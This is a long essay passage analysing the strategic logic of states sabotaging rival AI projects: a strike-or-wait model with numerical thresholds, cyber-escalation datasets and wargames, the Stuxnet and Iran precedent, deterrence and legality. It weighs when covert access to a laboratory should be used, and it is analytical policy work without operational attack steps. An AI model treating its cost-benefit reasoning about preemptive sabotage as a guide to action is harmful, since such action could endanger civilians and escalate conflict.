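If it waits and the project turns out to be harmless, it loses nothing. If the project is a bid, the state strikes at the end of the period if it still has access and suffers the full harm if it doesn't. Its expected loss is

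q[(1 − h)(K + (1 − s)D) + hD].

Comparing the two, striking now is better when

q·s·h·D > K(1 − q(1 − h)).

The left side is the expected harm to the state from waiting and losing an attack that would have worked. The right side is the expected saving from waiting, since the state will then strike only if the project is a bid and the access is still there.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that q = 0.2, s = 0.8, D = 1,000 and K = 10. If the chance of losing access is 10%, the left side is 16 and the right side is 8.2, so the state should strike, even though it thinks the project is probably harmless. If the chance is 2%, the left side is 3.2 and the right side is about 8, so the state should wait. The two sides are equal when the chance is about 5%. The next table gives this threshold for other values of q and K.

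| Chance that the project is a bid (q) | Cost of striking 10 | Cost of striking 50 | Cost of striking 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Strike if h is above 24% | Always wait | Always wait |
| 20% | Strike if h is above 5% | Strike if h is above 27% | Strike if h is above 57% |
| 50% | Strike if h is above 1% | Strike if h is above 7% | Strike if h is above 14% |

Anyone can get the answer they want by choosing suitable values. A critic who expects governments to believe that superintelligence means ruin, and that sabotage carries little risk, will conclude that they strike almost at once, while someone who thinks sabotage could start a war will choose a much larger K and conclude that they wait.

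People also disagree about D. In his essay for Perry World House, Fearon argues that even a very advanced AI is unlikely to free a state from the danger of nuclear attack. If missile defences became excellent, a threatened state could try to smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. He concludes that the possible military advantage does not justify preemptive attacks. In the first example, with h at 10%, halving D to 500 would lower the left side to 8, just below 8.2, so the state should wait. Delaney thinks China would be unlikely to lose its power if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's, so D would also be smaller for a Chinese government that expected this.

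A longer wait also strengthens the case for striking first, because the risk of losing access accumulates. A 2% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over six months, so the same government with the same foothold should wait if it expects an answer in one month and strike if it expects one in six. In another Perry World House essay, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before the technology arrives, when nobody can be sure what anyone else has. She thinks faster and more visible progress could be safer. In the model, visibility helps because it shortens the wait. Speed is less clearly helpful, since a faster project may also finish before its rivals have understood it.

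The model leaves out one important reason to wait. Sabotage usually exposes the foothold, which the state may also be using to watch the project. If that intelligence is worth another 20, the loss from striking rises from 10 to 30 and the right side of the first example becomes 24.6. Waiting also puts the intelligence at risk, but a 10% chance of losing 20 raises the left side only from 16 to 18, so the state should keep watching.

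### When a rival improves its security

In the first example, raising h from 2% to 10% was enough to make striking better than waiting. A laboratory could cause that increase without changing its research, for example by hiring more security staff after a theft by criminals, replacing its old servers, or installing a patch that happens to close the intruder's way in. A rival government that expected this would have a reason to attack a project it had been content to watch.

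Security work can also make the rival more suspicious of the project. If the rival's analysts raised q from 20% to 30% in response to a security drive, and h was 10%, the left side would be 24 and the right side 7.3. A laboratory that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would have made an attack look much more attractive. This risk is one reason Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation.

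Finished defences have the opposite effect. If a laboratory can already restore a ruined training run quickly, s might be 0.3 instead of 0.8, and with h at 10% the left side is only 6. The state waits because an attack would achieve little, which is the effect Frelinger and Mueller want from resilience. The problem is the period between announcing the defences and completing them, when the attack still works but soon won't. A laboratory could shorten that period by preparing the changes quietly and making them all at once.

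### Saving access for a better occasion

A state deciding whether to strike today also has to consider what else it might want the access for. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice over many years and describes a means of getting into a system by two probabilities. Its persistence is the chance that it will still work next year if unused, which is 1 − h. Its stealth is the chance that it will still work next year if used.

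In their illustration, a die roll sets the stakes each year. Using the access halves its chance of surviving the year, and a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now. If unused access has only a 10% chance of lasting until next year, the owner should use it whatever the roll. If the chance is 80%, the owner should wait for a 3 or higher, and if the access is certain to last, for a 4 or higher. The owner of fragile access therefore has reason to use it even when the stakes are low, which is a general version of what the critics fear.

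In the same model, waiting is more worthwhile when the rarest events matter far more than ordinary ones, and a bid for superintelligence would be about as rare and important as an event can be. A state holding access in order to sabotage such a bid has a good reason not to use it up on an ordinary commercial AI model. But greater stealth favors using access sooner. With persistence at 80%, raising stealth from 10% to 80% lowers the best threshold for using the access from a roll of 3 to a roll of 1, because an owner who expects to keep the access afterward loses little by acting. A state that could corrupt training runs without being detected might therefore do it often.

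Axelrod and Iliev assume that the owner knows the current stakes and is uncertain only about future ones. In an AI race, a government would be uncertain about the current stakes too, so it couldn't simply wait until the stakes were high. Axelrod and Iliev also acknowledge that persistence and stealth are hard to estimate. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin offer a competing model that they say requires fewer hard-to-estimate quantities.

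The historical cases fit this idea only loosely. Stuxnet relied on four previously unknown software flaws, and Axelrod and Iliev infer that its makers were under pressure to use it before someone fixed the flaws. This is plausible, but they were explaining a decision whose outcome they already knew. They also give a case in which a government acted early with no such pressure. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare-earth minerals to Japan after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. China supplied 97% of the world's exports and could probably have kept that dominance for years. It got the captain back within days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for a bigger dispute. Leaders may use an advantage too soon simply because they are angry or want to look strong.

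### A wargame with access that might not last

No public record shows how often governments have attacked because they feared losing access. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to test how people might behave. The 580 players formed 115 teams and took part online and at universities and military colleges in several countries. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and took control of the region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

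The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. One group had a secret exploit for attacking the neighbour's nuclear command system. Another learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against theirs. A third group was in both situations, and a control group was in neither. The briefing said that the exploit would probably succeed and would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. It also warned that nobody knew how long the access would last.

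| Teams | Used the exploit in the first scenario | Used it in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Had the exploit and no vulnerability | 45% | 82% |
| Had the exploit and a vulnerability | About half as many | 92% |

Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second scenario. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of the teams with only the exploit used them, compared with 11% of those with both and none of those without an exploit.

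The most common reason players gave for using the exploit was to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought that using the exploit was less likely to escalate the crisis than an open attack, because it was covert. Schelling's reciprocal fear also appeared, as when one team with both an exploit and a vulnerability wrote that it had to assume its own command system was compromised, so it would attack the neighbour's to buy time. But among teams that had only the vulnerability, players more often said the vulnerability made them hold back, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Some vulnerable teams passed launch authority to lower commanders or to automatic systems, which made an accidental launch more likely. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in the exploit was more dangerous than fear of being vulnerable.

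The game is weaker evidence about use-it-or-lose-it pressure. Every team with the exploit received the same warning about how long access would last, so the researchers could not compare them with teams whose access was secure. Despite the warning, more than half of the teams that had only the exploit left it unused in the first scenario, and many teams saved it for the second. The worsening crisis seems to have mattered more than the risk of losing access. To separate the two effects, someone would have to rerun the game and tell some teams that their access was permanent.

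The game is also an imperfect guide to an AI race. The players faced no live opponent and suffered no consequences. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit much more powerful than a real one was likely to be, and Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* stresses how hard it is to gain covert control of nuclear command systems remotely. An exploit that blocks a nuclear launch might save millions of lives that day, whereas sabotaging a laboratory would at best delay a danger that might be months away and might not exist. The game's first scenario is closer to an AI race, though even there the neighbour had already seized territory.

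Other differences could make sabotage of a laboratory more tempting. Officials would probably find it easier to approve an attack on a company's training run than interference with nuclear command, which is among the most frightening things one nuclear power can do to another. In a later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that attackers have more reason to move first when a network depends on a few large hubs, because they can be more confident of doing lasting damage. They are less sure what an attack would achieve when the network has many small parts and many routes between them. She is writing about nuclear forces, but a frontier training run in one data centre looks more like a network with a few large hubs. Spreading the work over several sites would make an attack less tempting, but it would also make training somewhat less efficient.

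The players' confidence probably carries over best. They treated an uncertain exploit as dependable, and teams without one assumed they could get one. Officials who overrate their hackers would set s too high, which in the model makes them strike when they should wait.

### The "hair-trigger balance of AI terror"

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that MAIM would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Neither side could tell when the other's project was becoming dangerous, so each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and be ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the warning and adds that a side that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could block the attack.

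This veto makes waiting riskier even if the laboratory never finds the foothold. Suppose the chance of discovery is 2%, and the chance that a real bid succeeds before the state finds out is 8%. The combined chance of losing the ability to strike is about 10%, which in the first example is enough to favour striking now. A second foothold would not protect against a successful bid, and neither would missiles if a superintelligence could stop those too. Mazarr contrasts this with the Cold War, when both sides kept a secure ability to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that waited too long might have no deterrent left.

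A formal model from RAND suggests something similar. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the two would grow fastest by cooperating but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the game less stable. As with the strike-or-wait model, these results depend on an assumption about how governments value the outcomes. Root also finds that cooperation becomes more attractive when the game includes dangers to both sides, such as losing control of an AI or letting it spread to others.

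Mazarr doubts that the race has a finish line. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with uneven progress across fields, and many advantages to take years to become useful. If he is right, no rival would suddenly gain a veto, and a state would lose little by waiting another month. The pressure to strike first that he describes would then depend on governments mistakenly believing that the race could end suddenly. He acknowledges that beliefs matter at least as much as the facts, though he sees little sign so far that American or Chinese officials expect a sudden defeat.

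Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, describe the alternative to MAIM as "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack without having told each other what would provoke them. They also think that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. On this view, taking away a state's footholds could make it more dangerous, because it would have only violent options left. This fear is reasonable, but it also supports the critics' point that states would feel strong pressure to act before they lost their footholds.

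### Can a saboteur afford to wait?

A state can reduce the pressure to strike first by keeping more than one foothold. If each of two footholds has a 10% chance of being discovered and the discoveries are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%, well below the 5% at which the decision changes in the first example. But a laboratory that rebuilds its network would probably remove both together. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a rebuild and, without one, a 5% chance of losing each foothold separately. Each foothold still has about a 10% chance of being lost, but the chance of losing both is just over 5%. The second foothold roughly halves the risk, but the decision is still almost evenly balanced.

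A state that loses access can also break in again. If it has a 10% chance of losing access but a 60% chance of regaining it in time, its risk of being left without access is 4%, and it should wait. Breaking in again works best early in a race. If regaining access takes a year and a recursion lasts six months, a state that loses access after the recursion begins cannot regain it before the recursion ends. The pressure to strike would therefore be strongest late in the race, when the stakes are also highest.

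Defenders of MAIM can add that much sabotage is reversible and costs far less than war. A crashed training run loses some days of work and kills nobody. However, lower costs make an early strike more attractive, as the first column of the table shows. With q at 20%, a government that put the cost of a missile strike at 500 would not order one on suspicion alone, whatever the risk of waiting. The same government would order sabotage at a cost of 10 as soon as the risk passed 5%. If it sabotaged ten such projects, about eight would be harmless, and those eight mistakes would cost 80 in total, less than a sixth as much as one missile strike. Low-cost sabotage thus leads to more mistakes but smaller ones, and whether this is an improvement depends on how the victims respond.

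Reversible sabotage also doesn't have to stop a project for good to be worthwhile. It might delay the project for a month while the state finds out what the project is. That would suit the gradual escalation that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. But even a mild attack may reveal the foothold, and the state would then face the rest of the crisis without it. A state with only one foothold will be tempted to do as much damage as it can in its first attack.

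### If AI finds intruders faster

Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that as people put more effort into finding software flaws, each flaw would become less durable and its owner would use it sooner. They had in mind the growing market for undisclosed flaws. Such flaws seemed quite durable at the time. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that over three years, other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws found in two popular web browsers.

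AI systems that search for flaws cheaply and continuously could change this. An attack that needs four separate flaws, as Stuxnet did, fails if the defender fixes any of them. If each flaw has a 5% chance of rediscovery over three years, the chance of losing at least one is about 7% a year. If AI raised each flaw's chance of rediscovery to 30% a year, the attack would have a 76% chance of failing within the year. These figures overstate the danger to intruders who are already inside and no longer need the flaw they came in through. The greater threat to them is an AI that reads every log and notices unusual behaviour that a tired analyst would miss.

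AI can also help the intruding state keep its access, by maintaining several hidden routes or breaking in again quickly. Suppose defensive AI raises the chance of losing access from 2% to 30%. If the intruder's AI has a 90% chance of regaining access in time, the risk of losing it and not getting it back in time is only 3%, and the state can still wait. If that chance is 50%, the risk is 15%, and the state should strike. The decision therefore depends on whether the defender's AI is better at removing access than the intruder's AI is at keeping or regaining it.

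If defensive AI became good enough, the pressure to strike first would disappear, because no rival would keep access long enough to plan around it. The dangerous period comes before that, when rivals still have access but can see that they are about to lose it. Suppose a state learns that a laboratory will switch on a new AI monitor next month, and puts its chance of losing access at 90%. With the other numbers from the first example unchanged, the left side of the condition is 144 and the right side is 9.8. The laboratory could install the monitor in secret, but an intruder reading its engineers' messages might learn of the plan anyway.

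## Would sabotage of an AI project lead to wider conflict?

In the strike-or-wait model, K was the cost of striking, including any retaliation. K is small if governments usually respond mildly to cyberattacks, and sabotage can then be worthwhile even if the saboteur makes some mistakes. But if a ruined training run could start a war, K may exceed any loss the sabotage could prevent. Researchers have spent more than a decade studying how governments respond to cyberattacks, and most of their findings are reassuring. However, none of the attacks they studied hit a project that its owner expected to decide the balance of power permanently.

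### How governments have responded to cyberattacks

The political scientist Erica Lonergan writes in a discussion published by the Atlantic Council think tank that officials and academics long assumed cyber operations were dangerously likely to escalate conflicts. Opinion has begun to shift only recently, mainly because of wargames, surveys and statistics.

Many of the statistics come from a dataset of publicly reported hacking between rival states. Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, found that only 20 of 126 active rivals had engaged in cyber conflict. The Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, counts 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. The victim retaliated by cyber means within a year in 89 cases, about a third. Of these responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website,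 and most of the others were American operations against persistent Russian and Chinese hackers. Responses were rarely more severe than the original attack.

Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes an updated dataset of 433 cyber incidents up to 2020. Espionage makes up 61% of them, and simple disruption, such as flooding a website with traffic, makes up 28%. Only 10.7% were attempts to degrade or destroy the target's systems, the category that would include sabotage of a training run. On a ten-point severity scale, where 10 means mass death, no incident scored above 6.

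The data also suggest that cyberattacks rarely change the victim's behaviour. Only 11 of the 272 operations won even a temporary concession, and all 11 came alongside other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, mild sabotage to serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. Going by this record, the rival would probably neither retaliate nor stop, and the saboteur would then have to give up or do something harsher.

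In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks with equivalent effects and asked Americans how their country should respond. People were more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider explains that cyber operations may not arouse the same emotions as more open uses of state power. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports a similar experiment with 800 people recruited online. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred to go on the offensive.

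This restraint weakens as the damage grows. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) summarises research finding that the American public generally prefers to answer cyberattacks with cyberattacks but wants harsher retaliation for more severe ones, with no clear point at which an attack becomes severe. The public also doesn't decide whether to go to war. In Schneider and colleagues' exploit wargame, the players who expected a covert cyberattack to be less escalatory were planning the attack rather than suffering it.

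### Why victims hold back

Cyberattacks seldom do much lasting damage, which gives victims one reason for restraint. The political scientist Jon Lindsay makes this point about Stuxnet, whose physical effects were short-lived. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue that governments will rarely answer a cyberattack with military force because cyberattacks do such limited harm. A victim that would prefer to respond with its own cyberattack may not have one ready, since cyberattacks take a long time to prepare. However, War on the Rocks, a security website, notes that low destructiveness makes attacks seem less serious to launch as well as to suffer, so mild attacks may also be more common.

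Deniability also makes escalation less likely. The victim's government can avoid public demands for revenge by keeping quiet about the attack, and if it is unsure who did it, it has an excuse to wait. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a study in which the public supported an economic, diplomatic or military response once the authorities were about 60% sure of the attacker's identity, though the threshold varied with the suspect.

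Suppose someone sabotages an American training run, and investigators think China and Russia are equally likely to be responsible. At 50% each, neither reaches the threshold. But if China had announced that it would sabotage any intelligence recursion, the investigators might think it 80% likely that China was responsible. The public warning that makes MAIM a deterrent would therefore remove some of the uncertainty that has helped to keep cyber conflict mild.

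Rivals have also had time to learn each other's limits in cyber operations. Another War on the Rocks article, which surveys the arguments about cyber escalation, mentions a mix of deterrence and tacit bargaining. States avoid operations that might turn deadly because they fear retaliation, and they gradually learn what the other side will tolerate. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier training run, so nobody has been able to learn how the victim would react.

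Cyberattacks can even replace force. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian aircraft in 2015, a wave of cyberattacks hit Turkish banks and government websites. Valeriano and Jensen think this was better than Russian missiles hitting Turkish bases. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis compare this effect to a pressure-release valve in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). They argue, though, that it occurs in periods of relative peace, and that the same capabilities become destabilising in an acute crisis. If two governments each thought the other was months from superintelligence, they would probably behave as they would in a crisis.

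These explanations suggest that secretly corrupting a training run would be fairly safe, because it is deniable and kills nobody. Openly wrecking a data centre is probably riskier. Schneider (2019), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, lists features that move an act up the escalation ladder, including measurable physical damage, violence, harm to civilians and large economic losses. She places ordinary cyber operations alongside espionage and sanctions but is unsure where violent, strategic or overt ones belong. An attack that ruined billions of dollars' worth of chips would cause physical damage and a large economic loss, even if nobody was hurt.

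### How much the record can show

The record contains few attacks of the relevant kind. If 10.7% of the 433 incidents were attempts to degrade or destroy systems, there were about 46 of them. Suppose none led to military retaliation. Even if each attack had carried a 6% risk of retaliation, there would have been about a 6% chance of seeing none across all 46. The record is therefore too small to rule out a risk of that size. At that risk, ten such attacks would have a 46% chance of provoking at least one military response.

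Governments also usually avoid cyberattacks that they expect to be answered with missiles, so the attacks most likely to start a war are missing from the data. Under MAIM, governments would attack some of the things their rivals value most. Valeriano and Jensen themselves warn that a policy of preemptive cyberattacks risks "crossing a threshold and changing the rules of the game". They were criticising the more aggressive strategy that US Cyber Command adopted in 2018, which was aimed at foreign hackers. Sabotaging a rival's most important technology project would go much further than that strategy did.

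A government may also consider a larger response to a cyberattack than the one it chooses. After destructive Iranian cyberattacks in 2022, Albania considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. It expelled Iran's diplomats instead. A dataset would record this as a mild outcome, even though Albania had considered calling on its NATO allies.

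The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that nobody has experience of cyber operations in a militarised crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. It adds that academic research gives no basis for confidence that such operations would calm a crisis or leave it unchanged. The United States and China would be in this situation if either threatened to disable the other's leading AI project.

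### What happened in Iran

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with the American effort against Iran's nuclear programme. American aircraft had bombed Iranian nuclear sites three months earlier, so the precedent includes open force as well as sabotage.

Iran took no open military action in response to the exposure of Stuxnet in 2010. American officials blamed Iran for attacks that flooded American banks' websites with traffic between 2011 and 2013, and for the 2012 attack that erased data on about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Iran was also under heavy sanctions at the time, so it is unclear how much of this was revenge for Stuxnet. The conflict also involved physical attacks. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Israel blamed Iran for bomb attacks on Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia.

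Sabotage also failed to make Iran slow down. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, up from 20% and much closer to the roughly 90% that weapons usually require. Iran was negotiating over the nuclear deal at the time, so the announcement was probably partly a bargaining move. An AI project's owner could likewise respond to sabotage by racing harder or removing some of the human checks that slow research.

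On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites. The United States joined on 22 June and struck Natanz, among other targets. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar before a ceasefire took effect on 24 June. A second round of air strikes on Iran began in February 2026.

Nearly 15 years passed between Stuxnet's exposure and the bombing. Defenders of sabotage can argue that it helped Israeli and American leaders put off a war for that long. But it did not end the nuclear programme, and the governments that had used sabotage eventually turned to bombing. No one can know whether they would have attacked sooner without sabotage, or whether years of covert attacks made open ones easier to contemplate.

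The largest escalation came from Israel and the United States, the states trying to stop the programme, rather than from their victim. Studies that measure how victims retaliate would miss this kind of escalation. MAIM is designed to allow for it, because a state whose mild sabotage fails is supposed to try something harsher. Israel and the United States had years to decide whether to escalate. If a recursion lasted six months, a government might have to go from corrupting a training run to threatening missile strikes within weeks.

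Iran also had no nuclear weapons. North Korea did, and the United States did not follow its sabotage there with bombing. According to Valeriano and Jensen, American cyber operations against North Korean missile tests failed to halt the country's weapons development but did not lead to escalation. This is encouraging for anyone worried that sabotage leads to war, but less so for MAIM, since it suggests that a nuclear-armed state can survive sabotage and carry on with its project.

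### Can the target deter the saboteur?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the threat of retaliation might deter sabotage. They write that the United States declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders would then have to consider whether attacking an American AI project could start a nuclear war, and they might decide that American dominance was the smaller risk. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

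The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on civilians, infrastructure, or nuclear forces and their command systems. The 2022 Review also kept nuclear weapons as a deterrent against a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with very grave consequences. A cyberattack that blacked out much of the country might qualify, but one that spoiled an AI company's training run almost certainly would not. An attack on a data centre's power plant could fall in between, depending on who else lost electricity.

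Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American nuclear threat as evidence that vague red lines can deter. But if the threat keeps China from attacking the power grid, it may also discourage China from attacking the largest American data centres. The more effective proponents think the threat has been, the harder it is for them to assume that China would dare to sabotage an American project.

Schneider describes a related difficulty in American cyber strategy. The United States wants other countries to tolerate its cyber operations without responding violently, but it also wants to deter them from strategic cyberattacks on America. She asks how the two thresholds can coexist. The MAIM proposal is more consistent because it calls for every state to accept that its AI projects will be vulnerable. But the US government would struggle to persuade its citizens that a foreign attack on an American laboratory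 was part of a useful system of mutual restraint.

Wildeford and Delaney sketch an alternative in which the United States rejects that system. It would commit in advance to massive retaliation against sabotage, harden its projects, and make their progress difficult for rivals to judge. They admit that this would be risky but don't think it is obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear red lines and agreed steps of escalation. The United States could also still win the race, which some American officials may want.

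Threats to retaliate for sabotage may lack credibility. In his essay for Perry World House, *Averting Attacks Against AGI Development*, Karl Mueller writes that nuclear threats can deter even when they are doubtful, because states take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. But he is certain that some attacks would be too subtle or limited to carry much risk of a nuclear response. Smaller punishments are more believable, but retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race. It might gladly accept the loss of its own weaker AI programme if its rival lost a stronger one. To deter such a state, the leader would have to threaten something other than AI, and carrying out that threat would widen the conflict.

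The numbers from the strike-or-wait model can show how large a risk of war a saboteur might accept. Let e be the additional chance of war caused by sabotage and W the harm that war would do to the saboteur. As before, q is the chance that the project is a bid for dominance, s is the chance that sabotage works, and D is the harm from a successful bid. Leaving aside the smaller costs, sabotage is worth the risk when

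e < q·s·D/W.

The table gives the highest acceptable risk when sabotage has an 80% chance of working.

| Harm from war, compared with a rival's successful bid | Project is certainly a bid | Project has a 20% chance of being a bid |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 16% |
| Twice as great | 40% | 8% |
| Ten times as great | 8% | 1.6% |

A government that considers a rival's superintelligence as bad as nuclear war would take enormous risks to prevent it, but one that thinks war would be ten times worse would sabotage a doubtful project only if the risk of war was below 2%. Wildeford and Delaney suspect that Chinese leaders might hold the second view. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that letting a rival race ahead might also end in war. For this reason, e is only the additional risk of war from sabotage, and it could be negative if sabotage prevented a later war.

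Both governments may feel that their survival is at stake. This makes the saboteur more willing to attack, but it also makes the victim more willing to retaliate, which raises e. A rise in D therefore doesn't necessarily make sabotage more attractive.

### Self-defence or aggression?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance acts unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals try to preserve some balance of power. They think sabotage can be a proportionate response to a bid for dominance that might undo nuclear deterrence.

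If a project is a bid for dominance, disabling its computers is a mild response compared with submitting to its owner or bombing it. But the saboteur will often be unsure whether it is, and sabotage of a harmless commercial project is hard to describe as self-defence. Mueller notes that a preemptive war, fought against an imminent threat, may be legal, but that a preventive war, fought against a more distant one, usually isn't. A project months away from superintelligence is a future danger, so proponents of sabotage have to argue that a recursion makes the threat imminent.

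Whether sabotage leads to wider conflict depends more on whether the victim accepts the saboteur's justification than on who is right. An American company might believe it was automating research to cure diseases. If China then crashed the company's computers, officials in Washington would see an unprovoked attack on American industry, while officials in Beijing would think they had stopped an attempt to dominate the world. Each government could retaliate in the belief that it was defending itself.

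The proponents' claim would be easier to accept if states had agreed on well-defined safety and security standards. In an essay for Perry World House, Miles Brundage sees a critical difference between a preemptive strike and a threat of force against a state that has broken such standards. A preemptive strike is likely partly because no such standards exist. Under agreed rules, the victim of sabotage would at least know what its attackers claimed it had done wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope for agreed rules, but they expect deterrence to begin before states have any.

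### Fearon and Mueller on war in a race for AGI

James Fearon's case against preemptive attacks, in the Perry World House collection, depends on how hard it would be to escape nuclear retaliation. A state would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of them from arriving. It would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same time. Fearon argues that so many uncertain steps would have to succeed, with no chance of a realistic test, that even a superintelligence could not give its owner much confidence in the result. If the attack required 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9% reliable, the chance that all of them would work would be only about 37%.

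Fearon concludes that a nuclear-armed state that lost the AI race would still be very hard to conquer or coerce. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with America's but is far too dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. If China's leaders agreed with him, they would have much less reason to sabotage American laboratories, and American leaders would have less reason to race.

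Fearon also explains why a military advantage might not settle a conflict that sabotage had started. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side in a war between great powers could win even if it cared less about the outcome. In a crisis between nuclear powers, each side competes by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side with more at stake can prevail over a stronger opponent. If both governments believed that superintelligence would decide their survival, both might accept a very high risk, even if Fearon is right that the belief is false.

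Mueller puts more emphasis on such beliefs. He writes that an AI race leads to war only if it gives leaders a reason to attack and deterrence fails to stop them. He considers preventive attack the most relevant route to war, especially if a competitor seems about to gain a monopoly on the technology. Japan in 1941 shows that a state can start a disastrous war because the alternative looks worse, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel the same way.

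He is less worried about a major war than this comparison might suggest. Deterrence usually works, wars between states are rare, and he sees no clear reason why disputes over AI should be different unless leaders come to think that AI has made the world much more dangerous. He also argues that wars don't begin by accident, because somebody has to decide to fight and leaders tend to avoid risks they can see. China might not want to stop American research, since it could steal the results and try to put them to better use.

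Mueller thinks limited sabotage is harder to deter because attackers seem to have little to lose and can easily deny it. If an attacker has almost nothing to lose, even a small chance of success may justify an attack. He also warns that small wars can grow into large ones. He divides the ways to stop preventive attacks into protecting the projects, threatening to punish attackers, and reassuring rivals so that they feel less need to attack. These can conflict. For example, a state can't make its laboratories as secure as possible and also leave them exposed to prove its good intentions, as MAIM would require.

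Fearon suggests that hidden intruders might make war less likely, because a government that suspects its military systems are compromised will be less confident that a complicated operation would work and may be slower to start one. This applies best when both sides have the same doubts. If one side found a way to remove all its rival's intruders while keeping its own in place, it might become more willing to fight.

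### Private laboratories and shared computers

Iran's government controlled Natanz and could decide how much to reveal about Stuxnet. Private companies own the leading American AI laboratories, so news of an attack could reach customers, investors and journalists before officials had agreed on a response. The public might then demand retaliation that the government would rather avoid. The victims would also be civilians, which Schneider says is one of the features that move an attack up the escalation ladder.

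Private ownership can also limit the response, since a government may care less about a company's losses than about an attack on its armed forces. After hackers erased data at Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States blamed North Korea and responded with sanctions. But Sony Pictures is a film studio, and a government that relied on an AI company for economic growth and military planning would probably treat an attack on that company as an attack on the state.

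The risk of retaliation also grows with the number of companies a saboteur has to attack. Mueller thinks American AI is difficult to cripple because it is so large and diverse. Arnold counted about a dozen frontier laboratories. If a saboteur had to attack all of them, and each attack carried an independent 3% risk of serious retaliation, the total risk would be about 31%. Attacking only the leading company would be much safer, but another company might then take the lead.

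In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are often practically indistinguishable. A single data centre might train a new model, run hospitals' software and analyse intelligence for the armed forces. An attack meant only to interrupt the training could endanger patients or leave commanders without information.

The risk of wider conflict would be greatest if the affected systems helped to control nuclear weapons or warn of an attack. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, by James Acton, describes several ways a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack. It might mistake spying for an attack, or malicious software might spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones. Acton was writing about conventional wars, and a well-designed nuclear command system should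 not depend on a commercial data centre. But if an intruder tampered with the training of an AI model that officials also used to interpret satellite warnings, the officials might not know whether they could still rely on it.

Shared systems can also encourage restraint. Lindsay and the political scientist Joseph Nye suggest that an attacker may hold back when civilian and military networks depend on each other. If China shut down an American cloud service, for instance, it would hurt Chinese companies that sell goods through it. A saboteur therefore has a reason to prefer an isolated training cluster, where an attack would do less unintended damage. A laboratory could discourage an attack by running its training on the same systems as services that foreigners need, but it would then be relying on the risk to its customers for protection.

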